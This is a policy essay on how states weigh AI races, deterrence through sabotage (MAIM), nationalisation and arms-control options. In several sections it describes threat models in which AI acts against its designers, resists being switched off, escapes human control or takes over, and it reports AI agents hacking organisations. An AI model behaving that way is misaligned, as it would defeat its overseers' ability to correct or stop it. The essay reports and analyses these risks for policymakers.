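# How governments see and respond to advanced AI, and which state actions would help

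## What governments are responding to, and what they can do

Governments are trying to decide how to respond to advanced AI, which they mostly do not build. A handful of private companies, led by American ones, develop the most capable systems, and some say they want to build systems more capable than people. States can fund this work, regulate it, restrict rivals' access to the inputs it needs, take it over, or agree with other states to limit it. Officials disagree about which of these to do, largely because they disagree about what the technology will become.

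Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. No more precise definition is agreed. Speakers gave several at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, industry and research, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises. One speaker meant mental labour that a state could expand as far as its computing power allowed. Another meant a system that speeds up AI research itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Without an agreed definition, an emergency plan that starts "when AGI arrives" would start in different years for different readers.

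Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an official statement that uses the phrase may be about ordinary systems.) A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run a model, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Compute matters to states because the most effective way to build AI has been to train large models with a lot of compute and data, as Miles Brundage explains in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Chips are also physical goods, so customs officers can stop shipments of them.

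By late 2026 frontier models could finish substantial technical work alone, though unreliably. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with tools) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that scores on rival developer Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Models do worse on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

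### Why AI fits no single department

A fighter jet belongs to a defence ministry and a new drug to a medicines regulator. AI has no such home. It is, to begin with, a cheap consumer product: the blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes an OpenAI researcher's pitch that $20 a month now buys a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". (Zvi's own verdict is that the model is clever and often misses what the user wanted.)

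The abilities that customers pay for also have military uses. A model that finds flaws in a company's software can also find flaws in an enemy's software. The Federation of American Scientists gives drug discovery as the standard example, because research that leads to a treatment can also help someone else make a weapon.

AI can also do damage that nobody ordered it to do. Autonomous agents drove several prominent hacking incidents in 2026, according to the Indian Express. One of them, in July, involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI says the number of weeks its researchers recorded working on safety and alignment (making systems act as their designers intend) rose 77% between January and September, and that the growth sped up after it responded to that incident.

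The state mainly buys this technology and watches others develop it. Companies supply most of what outsiders know about AI and its risks, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. Even an inspection that a company invites leaves much hidden. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach the finding above. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. Officials who have only the published version must take much of the reasoning on trust. Company policy still determines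 whether outsiders get such access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### What officials are asked to prepare for

Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, put a question to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. What would the government do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones? Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, divides the trouble as follows:

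1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly hand its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables the victim's means of hitting back.
2. Systemic shifts: wide use of AGI might change what wins wars and builds influence, to the benefit of the states that adopt it best, whoever had it first.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
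4. Artificial entities: AGI might act in the world on its own, against its designers' intentions, and resist attempts to switch it off.
5. Instability: the race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, because states misjudge what a rival has or intends.

Each item on the list is only a possibility, and the list is more a planning aid than a forecast. It mainly shows why no single policy will be enough. A government worried about wonder weapons wants to move quickly, while one worried about artificial entities wants time for testing. Spreading AI quickly through the army and the economy helps with systemic shifts, but it also gives more people access to the tools, including some who would misuse them. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's argument, records his warning that progress on one problem could make another worse.

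Some of this preparation has begun in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as the senior US officials who would have to recommend a response. Mitre's contingencies include a loss of control and a technological surprise that puts China ahead. In a recorded version of the testimony, Mitre asks for advance plans for both.

### Three beliefs behind a state's response

Two governments with the same chips and intelligence reports could still act quite differently. Most of the difference comes from their beliefs about how powerful AI will become and when, what their rivals are doing, and whether anyone can keep very capable AI under control.

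Experts disagree about how powerful AI will become, and their timelines differ by years. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Newer evidence has not settled the disagreement. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who in November 2026 saw "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. The magazine calls that timeline an outlier and says most people who fear such outcomes expect them to be a few years away.

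By contrast, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks inside companies only when the tasks take about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure comes from the same measurements as the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Both numbers can be right, and officials will use the shorter task lengths if they need AI to be dependable and the longer ones if they worry about what it might sometimes achieve.

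Beliefs about rivals are unreliable for a different reason, which is that rivals may be pursuing different goals. Participants at the Capitol meeting warned against assuming a symmetrical contest for AGI. American firms stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If Washington mistakes China's effort to spread AI for a push toward AGI, it will prepare for a race that Beijing may not have entered. It could also mistake a push toward AGI for an effort to spread AI, and be unprepared.

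*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else. The second expects superintelligence to escape human control and to end or permanently disempower humanity. The third expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the existing order. The first two camps largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree on whether the builder of a superintelligence will be able to control it.

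Suppose a government believes that superintelligence is three years away, that its rival is one year behind and trying to catch up, and that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. It will probably invest heavily in its leading companies, remove rules that slow them down, guard their secrets and block the rival's access to chips, because on those beliefs its one-year lead is its most valuable asset.

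Suppose the same government still expects superintelligence in three years and still sees its rival hurrying, but now believes that nobody could control such a system. Getting there first would no longer be a victory, because its own system would be as dangerous to it as its rival's. A lead would be useful mainly because it gave the government more time for safety work. The same officials would want both sides to stop, would consider letting foreign inspectors into their own data centres, and might give the rival safety techniques that they would otherwise have classified.

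One policy, denying chips to the rival, could continue after the change. It was used to keep the rival behind, but it would now slow a dangerous project and give the government something to trade in a negotiation. To other countries, the policy would look much the same as before.

### The security dilemma and the decisive lead

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the general form of this difficulty, the security dilemma, in 1978. The steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. In a collection with colleagues, Kreps explains that a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and builds up, and the rival then does the same. Each begins to fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy later, which can make striking early look rational. She points to the period from 1945 to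 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

AI makes it harder for governments to judge each other's capabilities and intentions. They can count missiles in satellite images, but AI progress is difficult to observe because it lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Companies also decide for themselves when to launch products, and a foreign government may mistake a launch for a signal from the state.

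Kreps argues that if uncertainty causes miscalculation, a quick and fairly open advance to AGI could be safer than a slow one that is hard to observe. Brundage objects that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps explicitly assumes that governments and peer companies can see test results, the scale of training or similar signs of progress. Companies' openness about such signs was mixed in 2026. OpenAI published its agents' success rates, while Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from METR's report because competitors might use it. Such commercial secrecy seems likely to get worse as competition intensifies, though one company's redactions are weak evidence of what states would do.

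The dilemma becomes much worse if a competitor could win the race outright by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Amadori and colleagues lay out the argument that AI could provide one. First, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress stops depending on the number of human experts. The leader's systems are better at this research than anyone else's, so its lead grows. It then applies those systems to weapons and industry, until it can disarm opponents with little harm to itself and shut down their AI programmes by threat or force. The argument depends on every one of these steps.

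There is some evidence for the beginning of the chain. METR attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic, as of October 2026, to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute, though people still directed the work. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, so AI's share is still disputed. Whatever the cause, a doubling of pace at one company falls far short of a lead that nobody can close.

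The last step is weaker still, at least against a nuclear power. James Fearon, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could never rehearse it in real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from networks. He worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. If Fearon is right, the strongest version of the argument is wrong, but governments may still act on it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and a leader who fears that a rival is close to such a strike might attack to prevent it, even if the rival's strike could never have worked.

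### What a state can do

The instruments are mostly old ones:

- Funding: the state pays for research, data centres or electricity supply, and so speeds up the work it wants.
- Procurement: it buys AI for its armed forces and offices, and can write conditions into the contract.
- Regulation: it requires tests, reports or licences from developers, or lifts such requirements.
- Export controls: it requires a licence, or refuses one, for selling listed goods such as advanced chips abroad.
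- Espionage and sabotage: it steals a rival's models and plans, or damages the rival's projects.
- Takeover: it brings a company or its leading project under government direction.
- Agreements: it accepts limits on its own AI in return for limits on other states' AI.

Several of these measures apply to companies, and they can work only as well as the government understands what those companies have. According to the Federation of American Scientists, panelists at the Capitol meeting thought the US government lacked the institutional capacity to respond well to more autonomous systems, and were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI".

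### Four views of what states should do

People who want their country to stay ahead generally believe that AI will be very powerful, that rivals are seriously pursuing it, and that its builders can control it well enough. Supporters of deterrence also think one country could gain a decisive lead, but they believe its rivals would never accept it. In the best-known version of this argument, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state expects rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for sole control of superintelligence.

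Advocates of agreed limits doubt that anyone can control such systems in time, so they want states to hold back together. The fourth view puts resilience and ordinary regulation first. Some of its supporters expect slower or less dramatic change, and others don't want to base policy on a predicted date. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats AI as a competition and argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a national AI strategy.

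Evidence can at least partly settle the disagreements among these four views. The questions include what the most influential governments believe, whether their actions match their statements, and whether rivalry leads them to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. A strategy of staying ahead depends on whether export controls on chips slow a rival down. A treaty is of little use unless each side can verify that the other is complying. All four views also rely on officials to judge a fast-moving technology correctly, so it matters which efforts, if any, have improved those judgments.

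## The case for staying ahead of rivals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay series arguing that the United States must reach the most advanced AI first. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could advance military technology by decades within a few years. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers but had far better technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

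Aschenbrenner also cares a great deal about who builds superintelligence first. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and popular revolts, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police, and software that checks every citizen for dissent, might never lose power. A safety treaty with such a ruler seems "fanciful" to him, because any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by breaking out of the treaty. He wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects.

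US government bodies have used similar language, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. When President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, he told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). This is a much more modest aim than building a superintelligence before China does, because Trump uses the phrase to mean AI in general and wants to lead an industry. In November,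 he promised to work with states that want to become rich from AI.

Companies also make this case. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks for policies that would secure democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities over developers in China. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in such policies. Its argument is milder than Aschenbrenner's because it rejects the idea that there is a point after which one side has won for good.

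### Four assumptions behind a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing narrowly. A state races if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly in order to get AGI before anyone else. It therefore avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. (By AGI they mean systems at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field, which is a demanding definition.) They find four assumptions behind the view:

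1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI, while competitors do not, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing, or probably will.

Some critics of racing grant that AGI may come soon, but others question the timing. Kannegieter (2024), in the legal publication Lawfare, complained that Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, possibly 2027, rested on assumptions that "demand further scrutiny". That complaint has only partly held up, since AI agents can now do substantial research tasks, though not dependably. Supporters of racing can answer that the date matters less than the preparation time. Aschenbrenner estimates that securing the laboratories and briefing officials would take a couple of years, and a government that waits for proof won't have that long. This is a good reason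 to prepare but a weaker reason to remove safety rules now, because a rival would have plenty of time to catch up if AGI were 15 years away.

The claim that the leader would gain a decisive advantage is easier to dispute. Aschenbrenner's argument requires some level of capability at which AI defeats everything below it, including AI one step behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an owner might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. A gap that large is hard to keep, because a rival can train its own models on the leader's outputs (distillation), steal the leader's model, or sabotage its data centres. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced state attackers. Very fast progress might open a bigger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control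 of its own systems, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that once AI does most AI research, even a lead of a few months could mean the difference between roughly human-level systems and vastly better ones. He also expects the leader to be able to find submarines and destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon objects that no attacker could rehearse such a strike.

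Others make a milder case for staying ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, and his company's argument doesn't depend on world domination. Anthropic points to its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into attacks. Had a Chinese developer built that model first, Beijing would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Such an advantage is worth having even if it lasts half a year. This milder claim survives the objection, but it justifies much less risk because the advantage is temporary and other countries can recover from being second.

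Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it matters who wins. Their answer is that the winner has to survive its own victory. They list five ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

- Misaligned AGI takes over.
- A group in control of obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A state that expects to lose the race starts a preventive war.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until institutions collapse.
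- People hand over power gradually, because each of them gains by relying on AI a little more.

Technical work on alignment deals directly with the risk of human extinction but not with the risk of a rival's victory. Extinction might also be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case a state should not accept much extra risk of extinction to prevent that victory.

One argument for staying ahead is that if someone will build AGI anyway, the most careful builder should be first. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites US government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse and don't show which country's developers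 would keep control of a superintelligence. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes the longer-term argument that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might give most beings reasonable welfare but would probably miss the far greater value that continued moral progress could bring.

The remaining question is what the rival intends. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to AGI under way, because governments were investing little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many frontier models as open-weight. A state that declares a race in those conditions may start one. Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument, however, did not depend on China already racing. He assumed that Beijing would make an extraordinary effort once it understood the stakes, and that it could catch up by building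 more power stations and stealing algorithms. A later section covers what China has done, but the signs of a race can change quickly. By May 2026 Anthropic thought Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models to themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also express the dispute as a game between two states. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state, and only their order matters.

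| Outcome for the state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. The two researchers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last version. That is correct only in the strict sense, because racing still never does worse than holding back. Both yield 3 if the rival holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. With those payoffs, a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

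So their case depends on a claim the table leaves out, that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They argue for this claim directly and propose deterrence and agreements to make it more likely to hold. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

### Spending a lead on safety

Many people who want to stay ahead also think AI is dangerous, and they see a lead as the best protection. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines the leading country pausing for six months during the most dangerous period, or moving much of its computing power from building stronger systems to learning how to control them. Only a country well ahead could do either without losing its lead. With a lead of two months, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety". Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese models are close behind,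 companies will skip tests and governments will hesitate to require them.

By this reasoning the size of the lead matters more than having one, and in 2026 the lead was small. Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were at least several months ahead. Amodei has since proposed that developers pause for 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. A six-month lead would cover two 90-day pauses if the rival never paused, but theft could erase the whole lead in a day.

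A state that has raced to build a lead may also never pause development to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the strongest system stays below the level its builders know how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to cross that level, but the warning is useful only if someone can then hold development back, and racing weakens that ability. Racing also leaves less time for study, so if it doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

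Supporters reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and will eventually use them as assistants, so slowing all AI development would slow safety work too. This seems right about technical research, but it applies much less to legislation and diplomacy, which take time however good the models are.

At least one developer has given up a little of its lead. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back some releases. A company that does this alone loses ground to American competitors as well as Chinese ones, and Amodei now wants Congress to bind all of them. Aschenbrenner foresaw this difficulty in 2024. Several competing companies share a national lead, and he didn't think they could coordinate its use without the government.

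### What a takeover could mean in law

Aschenbrenner concludes that the state will and should take charge of the leading projects. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, he calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Others want a takeover for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to oligarchs owning it. In the United States, "takeover" can mean four different things, which require very different legal powers.

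- Full nationalisation: the state owns the companies, or at least their models and data centres, and employs the researchers. Congress would almost certainly have to authorise it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without such authority (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*), and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes.
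- A merged national project: the leading developers and cloud companies combine in a joint venture under government direction. Congress would have to provide the money, and the government would have to settle any antitrust objections to a merger of competitors.
- Contracts with security conditions: the companies stay private but accept vetting, monitoring and secure sites in return for government work, much as the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed do. Ordinary procurement law and money from Congress would usually be enough. The conditions cover only what is in the contract.
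- Informal steering: officials use meetings, pressure and voluntary pledges. This needs no new law, and a company that breaks its word faces no penalty for doing so.

A president who wanted to act quickly might use the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control the distribution of essential supplies. By taking most of the available computing power for its own project, the government could in effect ban large training runs anywhere else, which would be close to nationalisation. She adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

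Part-ownership would be a much smaller step. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate the shares. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes calls for non-voting public shares, which would bring in money but give the government no control, and for "golden shares", which would let it veto decisions that threaten public safety. Neither kind of share would protect a model from spies or put officials in command of a project.

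### The forecast for 2027 or 2028

Situational Awareness predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after the first terrifying demonstrations of AI's abilities. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

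Some frightening demonstrations of AI capabilities have already happened. AI agents hacked outside organisations in 2026, and on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had discovered an attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan. The same day, the heads of several leading AI companies called for government oversight or shared limits.

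iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI and says that nobody can hold the technology back.

The Trump administration has given security officials a role in AI without taking over any of the industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal agencies. It is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A secret crash programme would not consult so widely. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that "American innovators"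 would continue to power development. Under their voluntary accord with the White House, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

All of this is informal steering, apart from some ordinary law enforcement. A classified project could exist, but it would be hard for hundreds of well-known researchers to move to a secure site unnoticed.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project could still come true by the end of 2028, and he warned that the government would be late. He recalls that Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb began only in December 1941. He also expected frightening demonstrations to make a government project the only plausible response, but so far they have led to a coordinating body and a promise of audits. His definition is loose enough to cover a joint venture like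 Boeing's relationship with the Pentagon, so one large defence contract in 2027 might seem to prove him right. A fairer test would be whether research teams had merged under government command.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner thinks the security of model weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model) would alone justify a government project. In 2024 he warned that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Outsiders can't check either claim. The need for state help is better supported. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that, without government assistance, it may be impossible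 to stop determined states from stealing weights.

The government could assist without a merger, however, by guarding several companies under contract. One site would be easier to defend than five, but a single theft there would expose everything, and a single act of sabotage could stop the whole national effort.

A merged project would also end the domestic race. It could pause for three months without losing customers to a domestic competitor, so merging is the most direct way to let the leader use its lead to slow down. But foreign governments already struggle to tell commercial plans from military ones, and a state project created to win the race would leave them little doubt that it was military. Any government that believed AGI brings a decisive advantage would then have a strong reason to race, or to attack the project before it finished.

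Both sides have a serious worry about the concentration of power. Aschenbrenner fears company bosses who could "literally coup the US government" with superintelligence. He prefers courts, Congress and a military chain of command that have lasted for centuries, and notes that an AI company's special governance structure collapsed the first time it was tested. One of the safeguards he lists is generals who refuse illegal orders. Yet an American president in charge of the only superintelligence project would have the same obedient machines that, Aschenbrenner argues, would replace a dictator's disobedient soldiers.

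Adam Thierer objects to the whole approach in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history should make people suspicious of the current calls, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to centralise AI development and asks how a centralised project could be made less dangerous. She warns that a careless one might harm national security more than leaving AI to private companies. Her design includes an emergency stop that technical staff as well as leaders could trigger, a protected channel for dissent, and a team that prepares for diplomacy in case AGI cannot be built safely. It also includes a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse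 a new training run. Congress would have to grant that power, and the board would have to be willing to use it even though the project was founded on a sense of urgency.

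## The case for deterring any bid for sole control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a country raced to build superintelligence first, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the prospect of sabotage could keep every country from trying. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still have hit back.

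Their argument runs in four steps:

1. A bid for sole control threatens every rival. If the builder controls its superintelligence, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. A promise of peaceful use won't reassure rivals, because they could not enforce it afterwards.
2. Rivals can see the bid. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, and most developers guard their secrets poorly.
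3. Rivals can disable the project. They can corrupt its training runs, attack its buildings or block its supply of chips.
4. So nobody bids. A state that expects to lose the project, and perhaps to start a war, does better to hold back.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about a bid for sole control through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They think, as Aschenbrenner does, that this could turn a small lead into a huge one, so a rival would have to act before that happened.

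Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect anyone to begin with missiles. They describe a ladder of responses, which gives the builder several chances to back down:

1. Espionage: the rival finds out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage: it secretly spoils training runs or equipment.
3. Overt cyberattacks: it openly disables the project's computers.
4. Physical attacks: it destroys data centres or their power supply.
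5. Wider hostilities: it threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To maintain the escalation ladder, governments would also need to tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually allow inspections. Inspections would help a government avoid attacking a site that only runs a consumer chatbot.

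The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists, partly by controlling advanced chips and guarding model weights. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and securing the country's own supply of chips. Nonproliferation is hard to reconcile with deterrence, which works only while rival states can get into each other's projects. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want developers to reach level five, the top of the security scale. Developers would need security that stops terrorist groups but still lets Chinese intelligence in, which is hard to design. Aschenbrenner instead wants a site that no foreign state can enter.

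### An illustration with numbers

This case is invented, and its numbers only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that a state strikes a rival's project if:

chance that the project gives dominance × chance that the strike stops it × loss if dominated > cost of retaliation

If the two chances are 0.2 and 0.5 and being dominated is a loss of 100 units, the left side is 10, so the state strikes only if the expected damage from retaliation is below 10. A 10% chance of a war that does 150 units of damage gives an expected damage of 15, which is enough to deter the state.

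The table changes only the chance that the project gives dominance.

| Chance of dominance | Limit on the cost of retaliation | Does the state strike if retaliation costs 15? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | No |
| 0.2 | 10 | No |
| 0.6 | 30 | Yes |

Someone who accepts James Fearon's argument that AGI won't make a disarming strike reliable would pick a number near the top of the table, while someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument would pick one near the bottom. The builder has to guess what its rival believes. If the builder thinks the number is about 0.2 and assumes that the rival agrees, it will dismiss the threat as a bluff. A rival that believes 0.6 will then attack, and the two will be at war because they judged the same technology differently.

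The formula leaves out the danger that the builder loses control of the AI. If the rival assigns a further 0.2 probability to that, with the same loss of 100, its limit doubles from 10 to 20 and it strikes. A government could therefore decide that the threat is worth carrying out even if it doubted that anyone would achieve dominance.

### Recognising a bid

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could tell a bid for sole control from ordinary AI work. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, having spent considerably less than American developers spend on frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release surprised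 them. Arnold adds that spies would have to watch many companies at many sites, and that a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to confirm it. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it.

Washington could misjudge whether a bid for sole control had begun. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

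Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, because fearful states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the practice. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it is less convincing as a defence of the policy, because a government that has promised to attack certain projects has committed itself to attacking even when it has misjudged a project.

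They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. A state needs a believable threat to get inspections, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later, which solves the problem only if espionage works fairly well. Even METR, which inspected Anthropic by invitation, did not settle how much of the recent acceleration was due to AI, and a spy would probably see less.

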